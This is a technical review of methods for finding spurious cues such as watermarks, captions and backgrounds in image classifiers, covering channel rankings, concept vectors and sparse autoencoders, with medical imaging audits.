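A network designed to be easier to interpret contained another text detector. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) replaced the usual multiplication by weights with an operation that gives a strong output only when the input closely matches the weights. For any picture, a neuron's output can then be written as a single weighted sum of the pixels, and the weights in that sum can be displayed as an image of what the neuron responded to.

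While examining neurons in a middle layer of a B-cos DenseNet-121, the researchers noticed several that responded preferentially to watermarks. They looked through the pictures with the 500 highest activations of one such neuron, number 341, and found that it consistently responded to text. They ranked individual activations, marked where in the picture each one occurred, and displayed the pixels that contributed to it, so the analysis was not pooled even though it began with channels.

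The 500 pictures came from only a fraction of ImageNet's categories. Böhle and colleagues conclude that watermarks are highly informative about the category. But neuron 341 also responds to text that belongs to the scene, which is much more common in some categories than in others, so the uneven distribution would be unsurprising even if none of the pictures had a watermark. The distribution shows that the neuron's output could help a classifier, but the researchers did not test whether this network relies on that output.

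### What a person had to look at

A person had to look at images to identify the watermark. In the DORA search, the calculations produced a list of channel numbers, and a person labelled neuron 154 a "Chinese character detector" only after recognising the strokes in its synthetic images. Bykov and colleagues also noticed that the outputs for "broom" and "safe" were close, although the objects look nothing alike. They examined photographs that strongly activated both outputs and found that the photographs had only a watermark in common.

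The researchers may have recognised the cue more easily because they already knew what to expect. The DORA paper discusses the copyright tag on the horse pictures and the watermarks in ImageNet, and Klaus-Robert Müller, who co-wrote it, also worked on the SpRAy study of ImageNet. The search did not use this knowledge, but the people who interpreted its results had it. A less familiar cue, such as a faint scanner artifact, might have produced an equally isolated channel whose images nobody could interpret.

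A person also has to decide whether a cue is a shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this is impossible in general from the training data alone, because two causal explanations can fit the same data but imply that different features will remain reliable. The ImageNet pictures, for example, fit a world where cartons always have factory names across them equally as well as one where only these photographs do. Telling the two apart requires knowledge about cartons and websites, which a better statistic on channels or heatmaps could not provide.

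### Detecting text and depending on it

A channel can detect a watermark very well without influencing a prediction, because its effect on a category's score also depends on its weight for that category in the final layer. Suppose a watermark raises a channel's mean by 0.4. If the channel's weight is 3 for "carton" and 0.01 for "goldfish", the "carton" score rises by 1.2 and the "goldfish" score by 0.004. These weights don't affect the channel's AUC as a watermark detector.

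The AUC of an output category is more relevant than that of a single channel, because it reflects the combined effect of all the channels. But a category's score can rise reliably and still remain far below the leading category's, as is probably the case for most of the 285 sensitive outputs in GoogLeNet. ImageNet-W measures changes in the predictions themselves.

Bykov and colleagues linked the ResNet-18 channels to categories by feeding the synthetic images of neuron 154 and its neighbours back into the network. The network most often predicted "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" and "broom". These predictions indicate which categories the channels make more likely, although the images were designed to activate the channels far more strongly than a real watermark would.

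The 2023 study also tested the effect of removing channels. It used a DenseNet-161 trained on ImageNet as a fixed source of pooled features and trained a new final layer to recognise the 256 categories of Caltech-256, another collection of object photographs. It then repeated this without the channels that were most sensitive to Chinese characters. Removing the top 0.5% made the new outputs much less sensitive to the watermark, and removing up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers could choose which channels to remove using pooled values, without knowing where in a picture the watermark was. But they could rank the channels only because they already had a watermark to add to the pictures.

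## Can pooled features reveal a cue nobody suspected in a given class?

An auditor who suspects nothing in particular can take one category at a time, list the pooled features that add most to its score, and ask people whether each one responds to the object or to something else in the image. Keeping five features for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories reduces about two million channel-category pairs to 5,000, few enough for people to check. This approach has found hundreds of cues, but most published examples are backgrounds and companion objects, and the people who named them were looking at heatmaps.

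*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) sets out the basic procedure. An earlier method, from *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), chose features by their connection with a network's mistakes. Singla and Feizi object that a shortcut may cause no mistakes in the available images, leaving none for the earlier method to analyze.

### From a pooled ranking to a label

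Singla and Feizi used a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training. In this kind of training, an algorithm keeps altering the pictures slightly in whatever way most misleads the network, which must learn to give the right answer anyway. Channels in such networks tend to respond to things that people can recognise. For each category, the procedure is:

1. Collect the training pictures that the network assigns to the category, and average each channel's pooled value over them.
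2. Multiply each average by the final layer's weight for that channel and category. The product is the channel's importance, which is its average contribution to the class score.
3. Keep the five most important of the 2,048 channels.
4. For each of the five, find the five pictures in the category with the highest pooled value.
5. Go back to the channel's grid of values before pooling, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and enlarge it to make a heatmap for each picture.
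6. Adjust the pixels of each picture to push the channel's value up. The result, called a feature attack, exaggerates whatever the channel responds to.
7. Show all fifteen images to five crowd workers, along with a description of the category, and ask whether the highlighted part belongs to the main object, a separate object or the background. The majority decides whether the feature is "core" or "spurious".

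The first four steps need only pooled values. The heatmap in step 5 brings back the positions that averaging removed. The feature attack in step 6 raises a pooled value, but a person can see where the changes are in the resulting picture.

Singla and Feizi did this for 232 categories, chosen because the networks were either especially good or especially bad at them. With five features per category, that gave 1,160 pairs. The workers judged 160 of these spurious, across 93 categories, including fingers for "band aid". For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", they judged all five features spurious. Spurious features were more common among those ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher, so Singla and Feizi suggest that a thorough audit may have to examine more than five features per category.

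### Would the workers have managed without the heatmap?

The five top-ranked images for a feature come from one class, so they have a lot in common besides that feature. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, the images share ground, water and sky, and only the heatmap shows that the channel responds to the ground. In another, the heatmap covers both a cougar and some wires, but the feature attack exaggerates the wires, which shows that the channel responds to them.

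In the required explanations of their answers, the workers used the word "highlighted", which referred to the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times, and "amplified", which referred to the feature attacks, only 29 times. This suggests that they relied mostly on the heatmaps, but the instructions had told them to use the feature attacks only when the heatmaps were unclear.

A proper test would show some workers only the pictures and compare their answers with those of workers who also saw the heatmaps. Singla and Feizi didn't do this. They do mention a study by Wong, Santurkar and Madry that asked workers to name what several pictures had in common without highlighting any region, and they argue that this may fail when the pictures share several things. That concern is reasonable, especially for a small tag that viewers may overlook next to a horse, but they didn't test it.

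Heatmaps don't guarantee agreement either. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) extended the procedure to all 1,000 categories and published an example of a split vote. For one feature of "Alpine ibex", two workers thought the highlighted part was the animal, and one of them named its leg and head. Two others thought it was the mountain and the last chose the background, so the feature counts as spurious by three votes to two.

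### Sorting a category's pictures

Once people have labelled some features as spurious, Wang and colleagues use them to rank all the pictures in a category by how strongly the cues appear. For each spurious feature, they take the picture's pooled value, subtract the category's mean and divide by the category's standard deviation. The average of these numbers is the picture's "spuriosity". Computing it requires only one pass of each picture through the network, without heatmaps.

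The bottom of the ranking is as useful as the top. Otters in water come first and otters on land come last, so a viewer who compares the two ends can see that the last images lack water. The same comparison might help someone identify a small tag without a heatmap, since the tag would appear at only one end of the ranking. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether people can do this.

They did use the ranking to compare classifiers, measuring accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation pictures in each of the 357 categories with a spurious feature. For all 89 models tested, accuracy was 10 to 30% lower on the lowest-ranked pictures. The models also tended to have large gaps in the same categories, with an average correlation of 0.69, which suggests that much of the problem comes from the shared training data.

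The gap is weaker evidence than an experiment that adds or removes a cue, because otters on land may be harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to the missing water. The gap also can't reveal a cue that is absent from the validation pictures. ImageNet has only 50 of these per category, so a mark on 1% of pictures would often not appear among them. The carton watermark is on none of the validation cartons, so this measure could not detect it.

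### Features made of several channels

If a cue raises many channels a little, it may not put any of them in the top five. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem in *Spurious Features Everywhere* by looking for groups of channels whose contributions rise and fall together.

For a given category, let c(k) be channel k's contribution to the class score of one picture, meaning its pooled value times its weight. Let c̄(k) be the average of that contribution over the category's training pictures. Neuhaus and colleagues apply principal component analysis to the pictures' lists of contributions. Each direction it finds is a list of 2,048 numbers v(k), scaled so that their squares add up to 1, and all the directions are at right angles to one another. A direction's contribution to the class score of a picture is

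α = [Σₖ v(k)] · [Σₖ v(k) · (c(k) − c̄(k))]

The second bracket measures how far the picture is from the category's average in that direction, and the first converts this distance into points of class score. Summing α over all the directions, then adding the average contributions and the network's constant, gives exactly the original score.

Suppose that a tag raises the contributions of 20 channels by 0.06 each, for a total of 1.2, and that these channels vary only with the tag. No single channel would stand out, but the analysis would find a direction with entries of about 0.224 (one divided by the square root of 20) for each of the 20 channels and 0 for the rest. These entries sum to 4.47. A tagged picture lies 0.27 further along the direction than an untagged one, and multiplying this distance by the sum of the entries recovers the full 1.2.

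There are as many directions as channels, so Neuhaus and colleagues had to choose which ones to inspect. For each of the 128 directions with the most variation, they started from a plain grey image and adjusted it to make α as large as possible within a fixed limit on the total change. They kept the ten directions whose generated images the network most confidently assigned to the category. This favours cues that can make the network predict the category by themselves, which the researchers call harmful, over cues that only shift the score slightly.

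A machine-learning researcher then examined each direction, using the generated image, the five training pictures with the highest α, and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researcher marked a direction as spurious only if the generated image mainly showed something outside the category, the training pictures consistently contained the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per category, or 13 hours in all, and yielded 337 spurious features. A second person checked them and kept 322, in 233 categories.

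Neuhaus and colleagues say that the directions and their top training pictures are in principle enough to identify a spurious feature. That may be true when the feature is a bird feeder, but their labeller always had to consider the heatmaps too, so the study doesn't test the claim.

### Pictures with the cue but not the object

People can label what a feature responds to, but the label doesn't show how much an ordinary classifier depends on that feature. Singla and Feizi tested that dependence by adding random noise to the parts of a picture that a feature's heatmap highlighted. For the class "drake", noise on spurious regions, such as the water, lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6.

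Part of that difference comes from the size of the regions, because a larger highlighted area receives more noise in total. When the amounts of noise are roughly equal, the published effect for "drake" is still larger for one spurious feature (46 points) than for a core one (17 points). For "jacamar", a tropical bird, the effect is smaller for the spurious feature (22 points) than for the core one (38 points). The test would tend to understate the effect of a tag, because its highlighted area is small. Wang and colleagues abandoned the noise test, partly because its results depended too much on the settings.

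Neuhaus and colleagues instead looked for real photographs that contain the cue without the object. They sorted the 9 million pictures in another collection, OpenImages, by α. For each of 100 spurious features, they selected 75 pictures that two people agreed showed the cue but not the object. Pictures of bird feeders without hummingbirds were classified as "hummingbird", even when bees were on the feeder and "bee" was an available category.

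We can't tell from these 7,500 pictures how often a cue misleads a classifier, because the researchers kept only those that at least two of four classifiers had assigned to the suspect category. They also collected a few pictures without this filter, ten for each cue. The network they had searched classified six of the ten bird feeders as "hummingbird", eight of the ten scenes of buildings or canals as "gondola", and seven of the ten American flags as "flagpole". These samples are tiny, but the error clearly also occurs in pictures that weren't selected for it.

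The researchers also changed the class score directly, subtracting a spurious direction's α whenever it was positive. They measured the result by the AUC of the class probability for ranking pictures of the real object above pictures with only the cue. A classifier that ignored the cue should score 1. For the network they had searched, the subtraction raised the average AUC over the 100 classes from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ordinary accuracy only from 57.4% to 56.8%. The original network had usually given a higher flagpole probability to a flag without a pole than to an actual flagpole, and the AUC for that class rose from 0.279 to 0.819.

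The subtraction doesn't use position, so once someone has identified a direction as "flag", pooled values are enough to confirm that it drives the score and to reduce its effect. But researchers still need photographs to check that the direction stands for flags.

A network can have a high AUC and still depend on a cue. ConvNeXt-L, a much stronger network, scored 0.93 for "quill", where the cue is handwritten text, yet it still classified more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting without a quill as "quill". For the ice-hockey category "puck", the classifier the researchers examined gave that label to all the pictures without a puck. They explain that the puck is too small to see in many training pictures, so the classifier learned to recognise the players and the rink instead.

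### How many of the cues were small marks?

The studies inspected very different numbers of features and used different standards for calling a feature spurious. The second row includes the categories from the first.

| Study | Categories | Features inspected | Judged spurious | Categories with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi | 232 | 1,160 | 160 (14%) | 93 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 5,000 | 630 (13%) | 357 |
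| Neuhaus and colleagues | 1,000 | 10,000 | 322 (3%) | 233 |

Neuhaus and colleagues inspected twice as many features per category and accepted only cues that seemed able to trigger the category on their own, so the lower share in the last row doesn't mean that combining channels works less well.

None of the studies counts how many of the spurious features were text, tags or watermarks, or reports how much of the picture they covered. Most of the named examples are backgrounds, such as water, twigs and forest, or companion objects, such as fingers, flags and bird feeders. The closest to small marks are the handwriting for "quill", a label for "hard disc" and graffiti for "freight car", but handwriting can fill a page and graffiti can cover the side of a carriage. These examples show that ranking pooled features can bring text to an auditor's attention, but they are little evidence that it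 would reveal a mark as small as a copyright notice in a corner.

The missing count would be fairly easy to produce, because Wang and colleagues put all 5,000 pairs on a public website with their pictures and heatmaps. Someone could go through the 630 spurious pairs, mark those where the cue is text or a logo, and measure the size of the highlighted areas. The count would still include only cues that reached the top five.

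### Cues that never reach an annotator

Singla and Feizi's measure averages over a class's pictures, so it dilutes rare cues. A tag that adds 5 points to the class score in 1% of the pictures has an importance of only 0.05, far below that of a background that adds about 1.2 points in every picture.

Ranking by variation places such a cue higher. The tag's contribution has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so if the background's contribution varies by only 0.3, the tag comes first. But a tag that adds only 1.2 points in 1% of pictures has a standard deviation of 0.12 and would again rank below the background. The hummingbird feeder wasn't this rare, since it is visible in 15% of the training pictures and partly visible in another 15%.

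If annotators did see a feature for the tag, the tag's rarity would matter much less. An ImageNet category has about 1,300 training pictures, so a tag on 1% of them appears in about 13. Those are more than enough to fill the top five places, provided the feature responds more strongly to the tag than to anything in the other pictures.

Important channels can also crowd out a cue by duplicating one another. In the network that Singla and Feizi used, three of the top five channels for "badger" had exactly the same five top pictures. For "hummingbird", the top five channels all led to similar pictures and none revealed the feeder, but one of the top five directions did. For "groom", four channels led to nearly the same pictures, yet the workers called three of them spurious and one core. Directions at right angles usually overlap less, but two pairs for "lumbermill" had largely the same top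 pictures of trunks and planks.

Salient ImageNet's extended results list no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 categories in Neuhaus and colleagues' test collection. That count overstates the advantage of combining channels, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose the 100 categories from their own findings, used a different network and inspected ten features per category rather than Salient ImageNet's five.

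The analysis can also miss cues because one channel can respond to several things. According to Wang and colleagues, 63.8% of the spurious features are core for some other category. For example, the same channel detects flowers in both "daisy" and "monarch butterfly", but they are the object only in "daisy". Labelling features separately for each category solves this problem, but it doesn't help when a channel responds to two things within one category. If a channel detects both horses' ears and small print, and the ears produce the higher values, all five top pictures will show ears. The workers will then call the channel core and miss the print.

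Adversarial training may hide some small cues before the ranking begins. Singla and Feizi's network learned to resist any change to a picture up to a total size of 3, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, a faint mark that changes a 12×12-pixel square by 0.1 in each of the three colours has a size of about 2.1, so the network has learned to ignore it, at least in part. A bold mark that changes the same square by 0.5 has a size of about 10, which exceeds the limit, as does a faint watermark across the whole picture.

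Wang and colleagues argue that the patterns an adversarially trained network misses are mainly meaningless, so little is lost by using it to audit others. Neuhaus and colleagues found that the cues they identified also misled ordinary classifiers. But both studies started from what the adversarially trained network had picked up, so they would have missed a faint tag that only an ordinary classifier uses.

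## Do concept vectors and sparse features need positions to find a small cue?

A cue can have its own direction in a layer's activation space even if it shares its channels with horses' ears or is spread thinly over many channels. Analysts can look for that direction by collecting examples of a suspected cue and computing the direction that sets them apart, called a concept vector. They can also train a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as a few features from a large learned dictionary, and check whether one of the features corresponds to the cue.

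### Training and using a concept vector

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept vectors and a test called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). To find out whether a network's "zebra" prediction depends on stripes, an analyst collects striped pictures and random ones, records the network's activations for both sets at a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. Thirty pictures per concept were enough in one of the paper's tests.

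The analyst then calculates how the class score of a zebra picture x would respond to a tiny step in that direction:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations, and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into the score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

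The test requires a suspected cue, so it can't find an unknown one. It comes closer than a ranking of channels to confirming that the classifier depends on the cue, because the calculation runs through the rest of the network. However, it changes activations, not the image.

In the original concept vector method, Kim and colleagues flatten a convolutional layer instead of pooling it, so the vector has a separate weight for every channel at every position. For the last grid of a ResNet-50, that means about 100,000 weights, compared with 2,048 with pooling.

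### Captions planted in photographs

Kim and colleagues checked the method on a cue they had planted, a caption written at the bottom of each picture of a zebra, cab or cucumber. A noise setting determined how often a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct category name. With no noise, the caption always matched the category.

They trained four networks, each with a different amount of noise. As an approximate ground truth, they measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on the captions should do badly and one that recognised the objects should do well. For the TCAV scores, they trained one vector for each category's object, using ordinary pictures of it, and another for its caption, using captioned pictures with all the other pixels shuffled.

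For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption, including the network whose captions were always right. A cue can therefore predict the label perfectly without becoming the network's main evidence. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes used the caption and sometimes the object, and they used the object more as the captions became noisier. The TCAV scores followed both patterns closely.

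The researchers then asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the same thing from heatmaps. Each person saw maps from one network, trained with either 0% or 100% noise, and completed six tasks, one for each combination of three categories and two types of heatmap. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their heatmaps and rated the importance of the object and of the caption on 10-point scales. People correctly identified which of the two mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or picked the wrong one. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. For the cab network trained without noise, they thought the caption mattered more.

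The participants had to judge the relative importance of the caption and the object, which is harder than noticing that a map highlights some text. A map may correctly mark the caption as a possible cue without showing how much it matters. The TCAV analyst also had an advantage, since she had separate examples of captions and objects and received a number for each. The experiment is good evidence that concept vectors can be used to compare known cues, but not that they would have revealed the captions to an analyst who wasn't already looking for them.

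Kim and colleagues don't report a version with pooled activations. The captions were always at the bottom of the image, so a flattened vector could have had most of its weight there. Whether detecting the captions required this depends on the layer.

### Where positions make no difference

In a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, raising channel k at any one of the 49 positions raises the class score by w(k)/49 per unit. At the last grid, the sensitivity is therefore

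S = (1/49) Σᵢ Σₖ w(k) · v(i,k) = Σₖ w(k) · v̄(k)

where v̄(k) is the average of the concept vector's 49 weights for channel k. The vector may have an elaborate spatial pattern, but only its average over positions affects S.

A simpler way to build a concept vector is to subtract the mean activations of the control pictures from those of the concept pictures. Then v̄(k) is the difference between the two groups' channel means, so pooled data give exactly the same sensitivity as flattened data. S also equals the average class score of the concept pictures minus that of the controls, because the constant cancels. An analyst could therefore skip the vector at this layer and compare the class scores directly.

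The formula for S no longer contains x, so S is the same for every picture. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that the TCAV score of a single vector at such a layer must be exactly 0 or 1, and they generally avoid the last layer for this reason. The yes-or-no count can also be unstable at other layers, a problem that *α-TCAV* (2026) tries to fix. For example, if one training run gives a sensitivity of 0.01 for every picture and another gives −0.01, the scores are 1 and 0.

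At earlier layers the next convolution can treat positions differently, so averaging can change the result.

### A tag in one corner and a tag that moves

Detecting a cue differs from measuring sensitivity to it, and positions can help with detection even at the last grid. Take the channel that fires at 9.8 in the two cells a tag covers and otherwise varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the tag is always in the same two cells, the difference between the mean activations of tagged and untagged pictures is 9.8 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. A vector with these weights gives no weight to the other cells. The tag shifts its output by about 14 standard deviations if the cells vary independently and by 9.8 if they vary together. In the same two cases, the tag shifts the channel's mean by only 2.8 and 0.4 standard deviations.

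The same vector misses the tag completely if the tag appears in another corner. If the tags in the example pictures are placed at random, each cell contains a tag in 2 out of 49 pictures, so the difference in means is 0.4 in every cell. The resulting vector weights all cells equally, which is the same as taking the channel's mean. Flattening therefore helps detect a copyright notice that is always at the bottom left, but not a watermark whose position varies.

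Nicolson and colleagues showed this dependence on position with Elements, a set of artificial pictures that each contain four figures of varying colour, shape and texture. They measured the size of a concept vector's weights at each position, called its spatial norm. When the example pictures had red figures only on the left, the weights were large on the left and close to zero on the right.

They also trained a network on categories such as "striped triangles on the left". For that category, the vector for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the score for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from that of random vectors. A concept vector built from pooled values has no spatial norms to inspect. But the network itself ended in average pooling, so it must have encoded left and right in different channels, as the networks of Islam and colleagues did.

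A spatial norm can also mislead. Even when the striped examples had no preferred position, each vector had an uneven pattern that changed with the choice of random pictures. The pattern evened out only when averaged over many vectors. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) likewise notes that a vector depends on both the random sample and the randomness in the classifier's training. An auditor with a single vector could easily mistake such a pattern for the location of a cue.

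Nicolson and colleagues come closest to a real audit in a test on skin lesions. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and built vectors for three possible shortcuts: dark corners left by a circular lens opening, blacked-out borders, and rulers. The classifiers behind these vectors were 80–90% accurate, compared with 60–75% at best for medical concepts such as irregular streaks. In earlier layers, the spatial norms for dark corners were high in the corners, as they should be, but those for dark borders were high only at the top. Randomly flipping the example pictures made the vectors more accurate but barely changed this pattern.

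Accuracy for the corners and borders fell in later layers, where the vectors also had less spatial structure, so position probably helped to detect them. A ruler can lie anywhere in the image, so pooling should hurt ruler detection less. But the result for rulers was inconclusive even with positions. Results from one layer suggested that a ruler makes a malignant prediction more likely, while those from layer 4.2, the last block of a ResNet-50, suggested that it makes one less likely. Nicolson and colleagues had avoided layer 4.2 in their ImageNet tests because of the 0-or-1 problem.

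### A direction that detects the tag may not be the tag's effect

Concept vectors can be misleading for reasons unrelated to position. In one version of Elements, only triangles could be red. The network had a high TCAV score for red in the category "striped triangles", although it classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, whatever their colour. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use red, and that the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were entangled. A vector trained on tagged horse pictures and random untagged pictures would have the same defect, because it would mostly represent horses. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) therefore recommends that all the pictures used to train a vector for a shortcut normally come from one category.

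Even with the pictures restricted in this way, the direction that best detects a tag can give the wrong sign for the tag's effect on the class score. Suppose a tag raises channel A and doesn't change channel C, while more grass raises both equally. Subtracting C from A detects the tag best because it cancels the grass. If the weights for "horse" are 3 for A and 5 for C, a step along this direction (+1 for A, −1 for C) changes the horse score by 3 − 5 = −2. The test would therefore indicate that the tag makes "horse" less likely, when the tag actually raises only A, which adds 3 points per unit.

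Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks*, build their method around this distinction. A decoding direction reads a concept from the activations, and an encoding direction shows how the network writes it into them. If x is a vector of activations and z is the reading, they estimate the encoding direction as

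ŝ = cov(x, z) / var(z)

When z is 1 for pictures with the cue and 0 for pictures without it, this formula gives the difference between the two group means.

Practical tests favour the difference between group means for measuring a cue's effect. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) compared vectors computed this way with vectors from a separating classifier, using VGG16 networks trained on skin photographs and on bone-age X-rays, and artifacts whose true direction was known. The mean-difference vectors were closer to the true direction. For a timestamp, the channels with the largest weights in the mean-difference vector responded to the timestamp, while the classifier's vector also picked up unrelated features. *ConEx* (2026) also uses the difference between group means, citing evidence that it is more robust to disturbances.

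Researchers haven't settled on how to treat positions when they build these vectors. The reproducibility study takes either the mean or the maximum of each channel across positions and tunes that choice automatically as a hyperparameter.

A concept vector built from channel means can still locate a cue. Its score splits into contributions from each position, as a class score does, so an analyst can apply the vector to each cell and draw a map. Pahde and colleagues instead use channel maxima in their work on artifacts in medical images. A score computed from maxima doesn't split by position, because each channel's maximum may come from a different cell. Maxima are enough to rank images by how strongly they seem to contain a band-aid or a ruler, but locating the object requires the unpooled values in each cell.

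### Why sparse features prefer separate patches

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x, computes a longer list of feature values h that are mostly zero, and rebuilds x from them:

h = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Σⱼ h(j) · f(j)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and each f(j) is a learned direction in the dictionary. Training minimises the error ‖x̂ − x‖² plus a penalty λ Σⱼ h(j), which discourages using many features at once. Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. Nobody has to name a cue beforehand.

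A sparse dictionary can be trained on separate patch vectors or on one averaged vector per picture, and the choice matters a great deal for a small mark. The tag has a value of 9.8 in two of the 49 cells, and the faint texture has a value of 0.4 in all of them, so both have a mean of 0.4. If the dictionary lacks a feature for the texture, the squared error grows by 0.16 per vector with either input. If it lacks one for the tag, the error grows by 0.16 per averaged vector but by 2 × 96 / 49 ≈ 3.9 per patch vector. The average penalty for using either feature is 0.4λ with both inputs. Training on patches therefore gives the tag about 24 times as much weight as the texture, while training on averages gives them equal weight.

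A patch vector also mixes fewer things together than the averaged vector. Two of the 49 patch vectors contain the tag and whatever lies directly behind it. The averaged vector combines the tag with the horse, rider, fence and sky, so the autoencoder has to separate them all using few active features.

An autoencoder trained on patch vectors doesn't need their positions. It would learn the same dictionary if the patches were shuffled, provided they stayed separate. Its feature activations can also be averaged over the picture after encoding. Suppose the feature for the tag subtracts a threshold of 4 before the ReLU. Its mean is then about 0.24 in a tagged picture and almost always 0 in an untagged one, even if the background noise rises and falls at all positions together. With that shared noise, the AUC of the channel's plain mean was only 0.61. One number per picture is enough here because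 the threshold removes the noise before the averaging, which an autoencoder that receives only averages can't do.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of 909,873 CT and MRI slices. Each embedding is a vector from a pretrained network that summarizes a whole image. The features captured the type of scan, the plane of the slice, the anatomy, and the patient's demographics. Ten features recovered up to 87.8% of the full embeddings' performance on anatomical tasks.

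These are mostly properties of the whole slice, as expected from the arithmetic above, but the study provides little evidence about small marks because it didn't test for them. It selected features for description partly by whether their top images contained the same organs. A feature for printed text would activate on slices of many different organs, so it would score poorly and probably never be described.

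### Artifacts in pathology slides

Pathology slides suit patch-based analysis because one slide is too large for a network to process at once. In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) cut slides of breast and prostate tissue into squares of 256×256 pixels and used a pretrained network to turn each square into a vector of 512 numbers. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on 7.7 million of these vectors. Only 74 of the features were ever active, and about ten were active at a time.

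A pathologist interpreted each feature by looking at the ten patches, out of 20,000, that activated it most strongly. Five of the 74 features represented artifacts. The features would have been much harder to label from whole slides, because ten slides that each contain a blurred spot also have a lot of tissue in common.

The classifier, called ProtoMIL, multiplies each patch's features by an attention weight, which sets how much that patch counts, adds them up over the slide, and applies a linear layer. Feature i contributes

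κ(i) = w(i) · Σₚ a(p) · h(p,i)

to the class score, where a(p) is the attention weight of patch p. Averaging these contributions over the prostate slides gave a ranking of the features. Three of the top ten had no diagnostic value and represented out-of-focus areas and tissue borders.

The first two steps, learning the features and naming them, required positions. Averaging each slide before training would have replaced the 7.7 million vectors with at most about 11,000, each a blend of thousands of things. The ranking needed no positions, because κ is already a sum over the slide. Attention weights also reduce dilution, because they can give a few patches most of the influence.

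Sun and colleagues then set the artifact features and the other non-diagnostic ones to zero and retrained the classifier. Accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.6% on the breast slides and stayed at 91.6% on the prostate slides, while the AUC fell slightly, from 0.918 to 0.913 on the breast slides and from 0.970 to 0.964 on the prostate slides. The classifier evidently didn't need those features. Since κ is an exact share of the score, the original ranking is decent evidence that the classifier had been using them. But the pathologist judged only 75% of the features for the breast slides and 86% of those for the prostate slides to represent a single thing, so the remaining features may still carry some information about blur. Adding blur to clean patches and checking whether the predictions change would test this.

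### Clustering patches without naming a concept

Doumanoglou and colleagues also search without a suspected cue, but they don't train their model to rebuild the activations. They group patch vectors by direction, assuming that a patch usually contains only a few concepts. Each group yields a decoding direction. To decide whether a patch contains the concept, the method takes the dot product of this direction and the patch vector, then compares the result with a threshold. The method learns the encoding directions at the same time. It also uses the network's weights to favour directions for which uncertainty about whether the concept is present goes along with uncertainty in the network's prediction.

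Combining a concept's encoding and decoding directions shows how much the concept contributes to a prediction at each place. The encoding direction gives the concept's effect on the category, and the decoding direction gives its strength in each patch. Doumanoglou and colleagues use these pairs of directions to find and correct a network's faulty behaviour in a toy setting.

The clustering would work much worse on pooled vectors, because a whole picture contains many concepts, which breaks the method's assumption. The pairs it produces are more robust to pooling, because an analyst who has a cue's encoding direction can shift the pooled vector along it and see how the class score changes, without knowing where the cue was.

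### Chest drains, electrodes and printed text

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) combines patch features with a pooled classifier in an audit of chest X-rays. The classifier has to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat with a chest drain. A classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. To make this problem as severe as possible, Fel and colleagues trained on 576 X-rays with both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither.

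A pretrained network, RAD-DINO, turned each X-ray into patch vectors, and a linear layer made the diagnosis from their mean. The layer's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain (each present or absent) was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% when the researchers trained the same layer on data in which all four were equally common.

To find the shortcut automatically, they proceeded as follows:

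1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the patch vectors, allowing 64 to be active at a time.
2. Keep the 120 features that best separate training X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without.
3. Have a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, describe what each feature highlights and score it from 0 to 10. One version of the instructions asks about tubes and drains, the other about any cue that isn't evidence of pneumothorax. Keep the features that score at least 8.
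4. Score each of 600 further X-rays by the peak activations of those features, and compare the highest-scoring 40% with the lowest-scoring 40% within each diagnosis.
5. Compute the difference between these groups' pooled vectors, add further directions in which the matched pairs differ, and retrain the classifier with a penalty for relying on any of them.

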